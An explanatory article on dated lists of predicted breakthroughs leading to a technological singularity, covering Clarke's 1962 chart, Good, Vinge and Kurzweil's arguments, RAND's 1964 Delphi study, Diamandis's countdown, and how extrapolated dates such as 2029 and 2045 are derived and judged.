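# Lists of predicted breakthroughs on the road to the singularity: how they are made and how accurate they have been

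## What are lists of predicted breakthroughs, and what is the singularity they lead to?

A list of predicted breakthroughs is a table or timeline that sets inventions and discoveries which have not yet happened against the years in which its compiler expects them. One of the best known comes from *Profiles of the Future*, a book that the British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke published in 1962. Clarke's chart ran decade by decade to 2100. It put automatic translation at 1970, a landing on Mars at 1980 and machines more intelligent than people at 2080, according to the summary that Alfonseca (2022), in *Predictions by Arthur C. Clarke until 2020 (and beyond)*, made from a press clipping of 1963. (Transcriptions of the chart differ by about a decade on some entries, so the single years are approximate.)

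Each entry on a list of predicted breakthroughs is a prediction that a specific development will happen in or by a specific year. Many later lists end with the technological singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. For instance, the American entrepreneur Peter Diamandis called his 2018 list "Countdown to the Singularity". Such lists present flying cars, household robots and longer lives as stages on the way to the singularity.

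### What "singularity" means

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity has no defined value, often because it becomes infinite. Writers on technology borrowed the word in the mid-twentieth century for the idea that accelerating progress approaches something like a vertical line. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this use to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. The American historian Henry Adams had the idea earlier. He proposed a general "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, starting from the doubling rate of coal extraction, and concluded a few years later that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 or before. The word now has more meanings. Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories and pick out three as the most consequential: an intelligence explosion,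 a merger of people with machines, and a limit beyond which nobody can foresee events.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later retellings often drop this proviso, though Vinge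 kept it when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

Good's premises show that a better machine could follow, but they don't establish that an explosion would. Suppose each redesign doubles the machine's ability, and the first takes two years. If each later redesign takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many redesigns fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, and ability grows without limit as the four-year mark approaches. That would be a singularity in the mathematical sense, though no physical machine could follow the curve all the way. If every redesign takes two years, ability grows exponentially but stays finite at every date. If improvements become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, growth slows and may level off. Good's definition is compatible with all three outcomes, so predicting an explosion requires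 a further premise about how quickly the work gets harder.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, adopted Good's idea of runaway intelligence and emphasized how hard it would make the future to predict. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded". He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt at about the pace of natural selection, but people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would be as different from us as we are from other animals, and we would struggle to predict what they would do. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had felt this first, because their careful extrapolations now led to an unknowable near future. He also insisted that the superhuman mind is essential. He read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress, which without superhuman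 minds would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

On Vinge's view, a list should stop at the singularity, or at least present any later entries as guesses. If machines become more intelligent than people in 2080, nobody in 1962 could have predicted what 2100 would hold, yet Clarke's chart continues to the manipulation of stars and a unified world brain.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, gave "singularity" its most popular meaning in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which set the date at 2045. He describes it as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence and derives it from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Under this law, each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then flattening, but a new one then replaces it and climbs more steeply, so the successive curves together form a steady exponential. Fisher and Severini recount that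 Kurzweil extends this law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence. Critics have often accused him of making a religious argument here.

The idea of merging with machines is also older than Kurzweil, its best-known advocate. Clarke discussed it in *Profiles of the Future* and said it probably came from the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined replacing the body with machinery until only the brain remained. In the extracts that Arsov collected in *Quotes* (2025), Clarke asks whether the organic part will become a hindrance and argues that it must eventually go. If he is right, Kurzweil's merger is a temporary stage before the outcome that Good described, in which human intelligence is left behind.

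The three meanings of "singularity" are distinct. An explosion could happen without a merger if software redesigned itself in a data centre, with no link to anybody's nervous system. Brain implants could also come into common use through medical engineering at its ordinary speed, which would be a merger but not an explosion. Anyone who lists "singularity, 2045" has to say which of the three would make the entry true.

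### Steps as causes and steps as checks

A prediction that the singularity will come in 2045 is hard to test before then on its own. The intermediate entries give readers something to check sooner. In 2030, a reader can look at the entries for the 2020s and see whether the process is on schedule. The entries are also meant to show how the singularity would come about, since each breakthrough is supposed to make the next one possible.

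In his essay, Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent by themselves, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so he saw faster chips as a cause of superhuman intelligence. He also suggested nearer-term projects, including teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, portable access to the network, and links between nerves and silicon for artificial limbs.

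Vinge listed symptoms that people should expect to see as the singularity approaches. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. He also said that if machine intelligence is much harder to achieve than he supposed, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. Stating in advance what would count against a prediction is good practice, and Clarke's chart includes nothing like it. The symptoms vary a good deal in quality. As evidence that ideas were spreading faster, Vinge said that his own now seemed to catch on in eighteen months when they had once taken decades, but he conceded that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

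Does an early step that comes true count as evidence for a later one? It depends on how likely the early step was anyway. Write *L* for the later breakthrough arriving on time and *E* for the early step. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives

odds on *L* after seeing *E* = odds on *L* before × P(*E* if *L*) / P(*E* if not *L*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives *L* a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If the early step has a 90% chance of happening when *L* is coming and a 60% chance when it is not, the fraction is 1.5, and the reader's estimate should rise from 20% to about 27%. If the step has only a 10% chance when *L* is not coming, the fraction is 9, and the estimate should rise to about 69%. Most entries on a general list of inventions are closer to the first case. Better batteries were likely whether or not machines would ever outthink people,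 so their arrival is very little evidence about the singularity.

If a step is necessary for a later one, its failure to arrive rules out the later step, but its arrival removes only one obstacle. In Vinge's account, hardware is such a step. He expected the software to be the tricky part, with many false starts, and self-aware machines to appear only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. A list item such as "computer as powerful as a human brain" therefore covers only the part he expected to come first.

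In Clarke's chart, an early step came true and a later one failed. He predicted that people would be on the Moon by 1970, on Mars by 1980 and settled there by 2000. Astronauts reached the Moon in 1969, but nobody has yet walked on Mars. The Moon landing was real evidence about rockets but much weaker evidence that governments would keep paying for them, which was the condition that failed. In his 1999 foreword, which Arsov reproduces, Clarke admits that he never imagined people would reach the Moon and then abandon it, and says that the date of a return depends on politics and economics as much as on technology.

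The chance of reaching the singularity also depends on whether all the listed steps must happen or any one of them is enough. If five steps must happen in sequence, and each has an 80% chance once the previous one is in place, the chance of completing all five is only about 33%. Any one of Vinge's four routes would be enough, and he gave their number as another reason for confidence. That reasoning is fair to the extent that the routes are independent, but three of them depend on the same hardware trend, so all three could fail if hardware falls short.

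### The parts of a dated prediction

A complete dated prediction includes what is predicted, where, on what scale, by what date, and with how much confidence. Most entries on real lists include only what is predicted and the date. For example, Alfonseca's summary of Clarke's chart lists "individual radio" under 1980.

Clarke's entry describes the technology loosely. Soldiers carried two-way radios in the Second World War, so Clarke must have meant something more, but the entry doesn't say what. Alfonseca takes it to mean the mobile phone, which is reasonable. The entry names no place, so it is unclear whether a service in one rich country would count. It also gives no scale, so the verdict depends on how widely the judge requires the technology to be used. Motorola showed a working hand-held cellular phone in New York in 1973. A judge who asks for a demonstration, meaning the first working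 instance of a technology, could say the prediction came true seven years before its deadline. Alfonseca asks for adoption, meaning use by a stated share of people or firms (in his case, roughly, use around the world), and finds the prediction twenty years late.

The date is also ambiguous. In a chart with one row per decade, "1980" could mean by the end of 1980 or at some time in the 1980s. Clarke also didn't say how confident he was in the entry. Good was slightly more specific when he called his machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, which means a probability above 50%. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, so his prediction could be wrong if it came too early as well as too late.

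A complete version of Clarke's entry might read: "By 31 December 1980, at least half of the adults in the United States will own a portable radio that can make telephone calls; probability 60%." Most of that sentence is a resolution criterion, the rule for deciding whether the prediction came true, which is ideally fixed in advance. People rarely write predictions this fully, partly because they are duller and much easier to get wrong. A prediction's horizon is the number of years between its making and the date it names, so an entry for 1980 in a 1962 chart has a horizon of eighteen years.

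Once the predicted dates have passed, a judge can work out a hit rate, which is the share of judgeable predictions that count as correct under a stated scoring rule. Predictions too vague to judge are left out, so they don't lower the hit rate. A forecaster can also get a high hit rate by listing only near-certainties, which tells readers little. Calibration measures how well a forecaster's stated confidence matches outcomes. For example, about 90% of the developments a forecaster calls 90% likely should happen. A forecaster who calls ten developments 60% likely and sees six of them happen is perfectly calibrated but has a modest hit rate. Clarke's chart gives no probabilities, so a judge can compute its hit rate but can't check its calibration.

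### From Clarke's chart to the laboratories' goals

Clarke had already made one famous successful prediction when he drew up his chart. In 1945 he described worldwide communication through three satellites in fixed positions above the Earth, and by the early 1960s engineers were starting to build such systems. Alfonseca thinks this success encouraged him to go further. Clarke's chart gives dates, even though he calls detailed prediction impossible in the book's introduction and writes, "My only concern is with what, not with when." The press focused on the dates. Time, in *Science Fiction*, reported that he expected contact with intelligent extraterrestrials by 2030, artificial life by 2060 and immortality by 2090.

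Clarke's chart has artificial intelligence of some kind at 2000, but machines more intelligent than people only at 2080, next to interstellar travel and two decades after the remaking of Mars for human settlement. By Good's argument, published three years later, this order is wrong, because the ultraintelligent machine should come before the other breakthroughs and invent them. Later singularity lists treat the superhuman machine as the point the other breakthroughs lead to, whereas Clarke listed it as one breakthrough among many.

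Other writers of the 1960s were closer to Clarke than to Good. In 1964 Isaac Asimov described the world of 2014, with colonies on the Moon and, as Scientific American recounts, Mars colonies already being planned. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations for the rest of the century in *The Year 2000* (1967). Kurzweil changed the form by tying his predictions to measured trends in computing and giving them a common endpoint. His books of 1990 and 1999 had timelines, while his 2005 book scattered its dates through the text. The older kind of list continued to appear, and in 2001 Clarke wrote a new forecast reaching to 2100 for *Reader's Digest*, as Flashbak records in *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100*.

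By then the two traditions had begun to mix. Elon University's *Forward 150 / Back 150* groups forecasts that experts made between 2000 and 2006 by when they expected each development. It places a singularity, a space elevator and a Moon base in 2026–2045, and a Mars colony and time travel after 2045. Diamandis's countdown came in the next decade, and in the 2020s AI laboratories began to publish dated goals for their own systems. Such a goal looks like a dated prediction, but the laboratory can spend money to meet it and often decides for itself whether it has succeeded.

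## How are the lists compiled?

Compiling a list of predicted breakthroughs involves choosing the developments and assigning a year to each. Sometimes one person does both. In other cases one group chooses the developments and another assigns the dates, though readers can seldom tell this from the finished list.

### One author with a theory

Clarke chose every entry and date in his chart, and Kurzweil did the same in his books. Gordon (2016) calls this kind of work "genius forecasting" in *The Delphi Method*. Its main advantage is that the entries fit together and readers know who is responsible for them.

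Authors working alone tend to leave out whatever their theory doesn't account for. An author who believes that computing power drives everything else has little reason to list a recession or a change of government, though politics made Clarke's date for Mars wrong. Most of these authors also don't say how confident they are, though Vinge gave a range of years. Herman Kahn listed innovations but also wrote scenarios that dramatized several alternative futures, according to Time's *The Futurists*. Scenarios leave more room for uncertainty than a list does, but they are harder to score because the writer doesn't commit to any one of them.

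### A network of contributors

It is harder to tell who is responsible for Diamandis's 2018 list. In *Countdown to the Singularity*, Diamandis writes that he asked "the smartest people" he knows for their technology predictions for the next twenty years. He compiled fifty predictions for the members of his programmes. The full document, also titled *Countdown to the Singularity* and produced by his paid membership programme, Abundance 360, attributes the predictions to Diamandis himself, speakers at Abundance 360 and "selected members of the Singularity University faculty". Singularity University is a training company that Diamandis founded with Kurzweil.

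Diamandis doesn't disclose how many people he asked, how many suggestions he rejected, or who proposed and dated each entry. He also gives no probabilities and doesn't explain how he settled disagreements. Suppose ten contributors gave dates between 2025 and 2060 for AI that matches people in every area. The list's date of 2030 could be the earliest answer, a compromise, or the opinion of whoever Diamandis found most persuasive, and a reader would want to treat each case differently.

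The format also affected the dates. Every heading is an even-numbered year, so a contributor who expected something in 2027 would have had to move it. The list ends in 2038 because Abundance 360, the membership programme, presents the entries as milestones on a 25-year "journey" that began in 2013. The "countdown" therefore ends seven years before Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

The wording also varies between versions. In the members' document, flying cars start operating in "a few cities" in 2020, but in the version Diamandis published online they start in "a dozen cities", so a launch in three cities would match only the first version.

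### Collecting published statements

An editor can also build a list from other people's published predictions, as Elon University did with *Forward 150*. The university's compilers chose which predictions to include and which period to put each one in.

The compilers credit some items to one or two people. They describe the rest as developments that many experts of the early 2000s already accepted as likely, but cite no poll or count to support this. They also call every item "highly likely", so a forecast that most people in rich countries will be able to use a computer gets the same confidence as a forecast of a living, genetically engineered teddy bear.

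Both of those items come from another list. Most of the entries for 2026–2045 are excerpts from British Telecom's technology timeline, which Ian Neild and Ian Pearson compiled in 2005 from scientific and technical reports around the world. Each round of compiling removes some of the original context, and small errors appear. For instance, an entry about smart computers replacing learning appears twice in Elon University's excerpt.

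The sorting can hide disagreements between forecasters, as the singularity entry shows. It describes both Vinge's and Kurzweil's views, but the compilers file it under "2045 or Beyond", which is Kurzweil's date. Vinge's range ended in 2030. A reader who knew only the timeline would probably think the two men agreed on when it would happen.

### The Delphi survey

In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces the method to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank, ran experiments on how well groups of experts predict. According to Gordon, one RAND project combined the forecasts of horse-racing tipsters because the researchers could check the results within a day.

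RAND's researchers designed the Delphi survey to draw on a group's knowledge without the problems of a meeting, where the loudest person may win the argument and people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in front of colleagues. Answers are anonymous, and the organizers summarize the arguments so that a famous panellist's reasons count for no more than anyone else's.

The first published Delphi study was *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), by Theodore Gordon and his RAND colleague Olaf Helmer. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including Clarke and Asimov. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. They divided the participants into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, with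 an average of 14.5 replies per panel in each round.

The science panel worked as follows:

1. In the first round, panellists listed inventions and breakthroughs that they regarded as both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The organizers merged the replies into 49 items.
2. In the second round, panellists divided their probability for each item among several periods, the last of which was "later than 2013 or never". From each reply the organizers worked out the year by which that person gave the item a 50% chance. They then found the median of these years, with half the panel earlier and half later, and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the panel.
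3. In the third round, the organizers announced that the panel broadly agreed on ten items and invited objections. They picked 17 of the other 39 for further work, reworded some of them, and asked anybody with an unusual date to explain it. They did not pursue the remaining 22.
4. In the fourth round, panellists saw the majority's date alongside the minority's reasons, and gave a final estimate.

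Three items show how the dates developed. The quartiles are in brackets.

| Item | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 (1972–1988) | agreed, not dated again | – |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by altering genes | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widely accepted use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

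The predicted date for personality-changing drugs moved by 67 years in about four months, although pharmacology can hardly have changed much. Some panellists may have found the others' reasons convincing, but the organizers had also reworded the question, and some panellists had dropped out while others had joined. Gordon and Helmer admit that they can't separate these causes and that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous.

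Rewording had a similar effect on a question about machine intelligence. The automation panel first considered when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The organizers then asked instead about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150", and the panel's median forecast was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. After the organizers explained that the machine only had to respond to printed English questions, the median moved to 1990 and the upper quartile to 2000. The clarification brought the panel closer to agreement, but its median forecast was far too early.

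Agreement generally increased between rounds. Across the items that the panels dated more than once, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. But consensus can come from social pressure as well as from better information. Questions with checkable answers give better evidence for the procedure. In a large set of RAND experiments from 1968, anonymous feedback tended to make group estimates more accurate (Dalkey 1969, *The Delphi Method*). However, it is easier to improve a guess about an existing fact than a guess about when somebody will invent something.

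The Delphi survey also recorded confidence much better than the other lists did. For many items, panellists gave the year by which they thought an event had a 50% chance of happening, and the year for a 90% chance. The 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far away, so an event with a 50% chance by 1984, twenty years after the survey, would reach 90% in about 2000. Panellists also disagreed more about events they expected later. For an event that the median panellist expected in 2000, the quartiles were on average about 1988 and 2024.

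### What became of the 1964 forecasts

Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' medians into descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000. By 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, and people would have flown past Mars and Venus. By 2000 people would have landed on Mars, fusion would be supplying energy, and general immunization against bacteria and viruses would be available. None of this has happened. The two descriptions, where most readers would start to pay attention, contain almost no probabilities or quartiles, so they omit nearly all the uncertainty that the panels had recorded.

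In a later review of the study, which he calls cursory, Gordon lists thirteen forecasts as on target, including organ transplants, artificial organs and automatic translation, and five as big misses, including fusion power and the Mars landing. These figures don't give a reliable hit rate, because Gordon helped create the study and picked the eighteen examples from well over a hundred forecasts. He also doesn't compare them with their predicted dates. Automatic translation, for example, was supposed to be helping worldwide communication by 1984, but useful translation between most major languages came decades later.

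Gordon's summaries are also easier to satisfy than the original items. The panel predicted "reliable weather forecasts", but he gives credit for "more reliable" ones. It also predicted that society would widely accept drugs for changing personality, but he gives credit for "psychotropic drugs". The success with oral contraceptives is weak evidence of foresight, since American regulators had approved the first one in 1960, four years before the report came out.

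Other forecasts were too late. The panels expected a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000, about a billion too low, and around 8 billion in 2100. Bauman (2020) points out in RAND's own short retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, that the population was already 7.8 billion, so the later estimate was about eighty years off. Gordon and Helmer's picture of 2100 also includes newspapers reproduced remotely in the home, which the internet made routine about a century earlier, and household robots, which Diamandis's list puts in most middle-income homes by 2022.

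Defenders of long-range forecasting don't always think accuracy is the right test. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* argues that a forecast should help people separate genuine uncertainty from uncertainty they could avoid. The 1964 quartiles sometimes did this. The science panel put a direct link between brain and computer at 2020, with quartiles of 1990 and "never", a range too wide for planners to mistake for a firm date. But for fusion power, the median was 1986 and the quartiles were 1980 and 2000. The panel got the date wrong, and the narrower range made it look more dependable than it was.

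### Fixed questionnaires and forecasting platforms

Many surveys, including most surveys of AI researchers, have only one round. The organizers write the items, send everybody the same questionnaire and summarize the replies. This is cheaper than a Delphi survey and can reach thousands of people, but respondents can't add a development that the organizers overlooked or learn why a colleague disagrees. Whether the survey records confidence depends on the question. "When will this happen?" produces a single year, while "By what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this?" produces a rough probability distribution. People who reply may also differ from those who don't.

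On open forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, users can suggest questions, and anyone who registers can answer them with probabilities and revise those as news comes in. Each question must have written resolution criteria, so that the platform can score forecasts against a definite answer. Diamandis's entry on flying cars, for example, might become: "Before 1 January 2021, will companies in at least three cities each have carried 1,000 paying passengers in electric aircraft that take off vertically?"

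This requirement also excludes some predictions. Diamandis's entry for 2038, that everyday life will be "unrecognizable", would be very hard to turn into a fair question. Forecasters also have less reason to work hard on questions about distant dates, because they must wait decades to learn how they did. A platform therefore produces its best records on narrow, short-term questions, while most entries on singularity lists are broad and concern distant dates.

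### Which predictions get onto a list

All of these methods favour some kinds of prediction over others. RAND's science panel had to name breakthroughs that were both needed and feasible, so panellists had no reason to submit the correct prediction that fusion power would still be unavailable in 2000. Lists rarely include failures or predictions that nothing will change, even though "nothing changes" is often a good forecast. Diamandis's list includes oil companies going bankrupt and spies decrypting old messages, but no pandemic and no technology that its backers abandon.

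Compilers and editors also prefer vivid items. Diamandis gave members fifty predictions but published only nineteen of them online. These included two of the ten on energy and carbon emissions and seventeen of the roughly forty others. He kept flying cars and "teleporting" one's consciousness into a robot but left out the peak in world oil demand.

The same thing happened to the RAND study. The science panel's median date for breeding intelligent animals for menial work was 2020, but at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". Gizmodo reproduces a 1960s magazine article that presented the idea to housewives under the heading "Intelligent Apes Become Chauffeurs". Bauman, by contrast, understates the support for the forecast by attributing it to "one expert", when it was the panel's median.

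People continue to select predictions after the predicted dates have passed. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, observes that writers who think long-range forecasting is feasible cite a few old predictions that look prescient, while writers who think it is impossible cite a few that failed badly. Forecasters have little reason to produce a complete record. *How accurate are your forecasts (2009)* explains that professional futurists often can't publish work that belongs to a client, and that the client acts, or fails to act, when the forecast is new, so nobody is still paying to know whether it was right by the time it can be checked.

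Contributors often work on the technologies they predict. This is partly deliberate, since Gordon advises organizers to look for knowledgeable people rather than a representative sample. But he warns that finding panellists by asking experts to recommend other experts may produce a clique. People also enter a field because they believe in it. Diamandis co-founded the company Human Longevity, and he predicts in his list that the wealthiest people will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which life expectancy grows by more than a year each year, by 2030. The prediction may be sincere, but a panel of people who study why ageing is hard to treat might have chosen another date.

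Insiders can have an advantage in short-range forecasts. RAND's space panel agreed closely about events in the next fifteen years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep. The panellists knew the plans, and some were carrying them out. This helped much less with forecasts that went beyond the projects governments had agreed to fund. For example, the Moon base that the panel predicted has not been built.

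### Predictions as promises

Sociologists who study technological expectations treat public predictions partly as attempts to attract money, staff and allies. The Dutch researcher Harro van Lente described in the 1990s how a promise can turn into an obligation. Engineers announce that a technology will be ready by a certain date, funders and other firms make plans that depend on it, and the engineers then have to deliver. On this view, judging a prediction only by its accuracy overlooks much of its purpose.

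Diamandis's list fits this account quite well. He presented it to paying members as their shared future, and the online version carries a notice that the website may receive a share of sales from its partnership with Abundance 360. An early date makes a technology seem more urgent, and a programme about it easier to sell, than a date such as 2070 would. This is a reason to expect promotional lists to give dates that are too early, though it doesn't prove that any particular entry was dishonest.

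Promoters can reply that optimistic predictions are partly self-fulfilling. In the standard example, chipmakers planned for decades on the number of transistors on a chip continuing to double, and each supplier worked to that schedule because it expected the others to. An accurate but discouraging forecast might have slowed progress.

Gordon and Helmer had already considered the problem in 1964, after a panellist raised it. A forecast can defeat itself as well as fulfil itself. For example, an announcement that the United States was losing the race to the Moon might make the country try harder. Gordon and Helmer rejected the idea that their own study would change history, but accepted that a panellist who wanted to influence events might have to choose between "what he thinks is right and what he thinks is true". Helmer's *Prospects of Technological Progress* (1967) is mainly about how forecasts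 shape society.

Gordon and Helmer also showed that a forecaster can still make an honest forecast when announcing it affects the outcome. Let *f*(*x*) be the chance that an event happens if the forecaster publicly announces a probability of *x*. The forecaster needs a value for which *f*(*x*) = *x*, so that the announcement is accurate once people have reacted to it. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and that an announcement raises this to *f*(*x*) = 0.2 + 0.5*x*. Announcing 40% makes the real chance 0.2 + 0.2, which is also 40%. A promoter who announces 90% raises the real chance to 65%, more than triple the original 20%, but anyone who believed the announcement would overestimate it by 25 percentage points.

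## Where do the dates come from?

Most dates on lists of predicted breakthroughs come from somebody's judgement. Others come from an industry's production plans or from calculations that any reader can repeat. The calculated dates matter most to the idea of a singularity, because Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on them.

### Extending a curve to a threshold

Trend extrapolation means dating a future event by extending a measured curve until it reaches a chosen threshold. If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is

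years to threshold = log₂(target ÷ present value) × doubling time.

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. Suppose that $1,000 buys a computer that performs 10⁹ calculations per second, and that a breakthrough needs 10¹⁶. That is a ten-million-fold increase, or 23.3 doublings. The threshold is 23 years away if speed per dollar doubles every year, 35 years away if it doubles every 18 months, and 47 years away if it doubles every two years.

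The target is usually uncertain too. For example, estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by several orders of magnitude. The roboticist Hans Moravec put it at about 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a more detailed simulation of neurons could need 10¹⁸ or more. The table gives the wait in years from the same starting point of 10⁹.

| Target (calculations per second) | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every 2 years |
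|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 17 | 25 | 33 |
| 10¹⁶ | 23 | 35 | 47 |
| 10¹⁸ | 30 | 45 | 60 |

An error in the target adds or subtracts a fixed number of doublings, so a target that is wrong by a factor of 100 shifts the forecast by 6.6 doublings. An error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait. Two forecasters who agree on today's computers could therefore publish dates more than forty years apart. Both could also be wrong because the breakthrough depends on something other than calculations per second, which no change to the target would correct.

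### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century to find a doubling time. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

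Kurzweil explained the smoothness of the curve by the succession of S-curves. He counted Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth period of exponential growth in computing, after those of electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Critics often object that exponential growth runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. Kurzweil answers that technology's main resources are human ingenuity and the tools provided by earlier technology, and that the physical limits on computing are more than a century away.

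He explained the upward bend with a small model of feedback. Computing power per dollar is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power in use. Together these two assumptions produce exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. (The formula at the end of his derivation has time squared in the exponent, which is slower than a double exponential, but the curve that he fits to the data is a true one.) With C for calculations per second per $1,000, the fitted curve is

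log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

To set the threshold, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain. On the curve, that capacity would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. By about 2049, $1,000 would buy the capacity of ten billion brains.

The first of these dates depends only slightly on the assumption that the growth rate will keep rising, but dates further ahead depend on it more. The fitted curve has a doubling time of about 1.2 years in 2000. If that rate had stayed constant, $1,000 would buy one brain's capacity around 2028, five years later than Kurzweil's date, and ten billion brains' capacity around 2068, nineteen years later than his.

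Kurzweil says that even if estimates of the brain's capacity are wrong "by orders of magnitude", his dates would shift by relatively few years. That is true if the doubling time stays short, because the shift grows only with the logarithm of the error. He also assumes that the simple calculations needed to imitate neurons will cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones, which by his count brings the date forward about six years. His date of 2023 therefore depends on a saving that no machine on his chart had demonstrated.

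### The steps to 2029 and 2045

By 2005 Kurzweil had halved his estimate of the brain's capacity to about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which brings the hardware date forward by only one doubling period. According to the German magazine Computerwoche, he then predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2020, that computers would simulate the whole brain by 2025, and that machine intelligence would match human intelligence in range and subtlety by 2030. He usually gives the last date as 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes him as saying that by then an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do".

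Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a second threshold. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the world spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines will add 10³⁵ calculations per second. That is a billion times his estimate of 10²⁶ for all human brains combined, and he considers a change of this size profound enough to call the singularity. He expects machines to match the combined capacity of human brains in the early 2030s, but doesn't think that would be enough to count as the singularity.

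Kurzweil's date of 2045 is the year when an extrapolated curve reaches a multiple of one billion, a threshold he chose by judgement rather than measurement. A thousandfold margin would arguably be profound as well, and the curve would reach it twenty doublings earlier.

The date of 2029 has a different gap. Kurzweil, like Vinge, needs software as well as hardware, so the full calculation is

date of breakthrough = date of sufficient hardware + time to find the software.

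Extending the curve of computing power gives a date only for the hardware. Kurzweil accepts this, and calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In a conversation published as Edge's *The Singularity*, he says many observers accept his hardware forecast but that the software is more controversial. His timetable allows a little under ten more years for the software.

Kurzweil expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, and he argued that scanners were improving exponentially too. They could already examine a frozen brain slice by slice, and he expected blood-cell-sized robots to be able to scan a living one from inside by 2030. But a sharper image of a circuit doesn't explain what the circuit does, and Kurzweil had no trend to show how quickly scientists would work that out. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, the biologist P. Z. Myers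 (2010) made this complaint about the forecast that scientists would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades. He objected that Kurzweil gave no reason for a specific date, whether one decade away or two, beyond a general appeal to exponential growth.

The software term can also be negative. If programmers find a method that needs less computing than the brain uses, the breakthrough arrives before hardware reaches the threshold. The calculation therefore gives neither an earliest nor a latest date unless the forecaster also has some estimate of the software term.

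### Allen's complexity brake

In *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known objection to Kurzweil's second step. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that there are three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought that science would have to accelerate massively to understand the brain by 2045, and they doubted that the other two ways would avoid this difficulty.

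Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow because, as scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to advance further. They called this the "complexity brake". They also doubted that a detailed scan of a brain would be enough to duplicate it. In their comparison, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats, an engineer with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy could not simulate its flight without also knowing how the parts work together.

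They gave no formula, but adding a brake to Kurzweil's feedback model shows what it would do. In his model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, and computing power is proportional to knowledge, so both grow exponentially. If one assumption is changed so that each advance becomes harder in proportion to what people already know, the two effects cancel and knowledge grows by the same amount every year. The historical record of computer speeds can't establish which assumption is right for the study of the brain.

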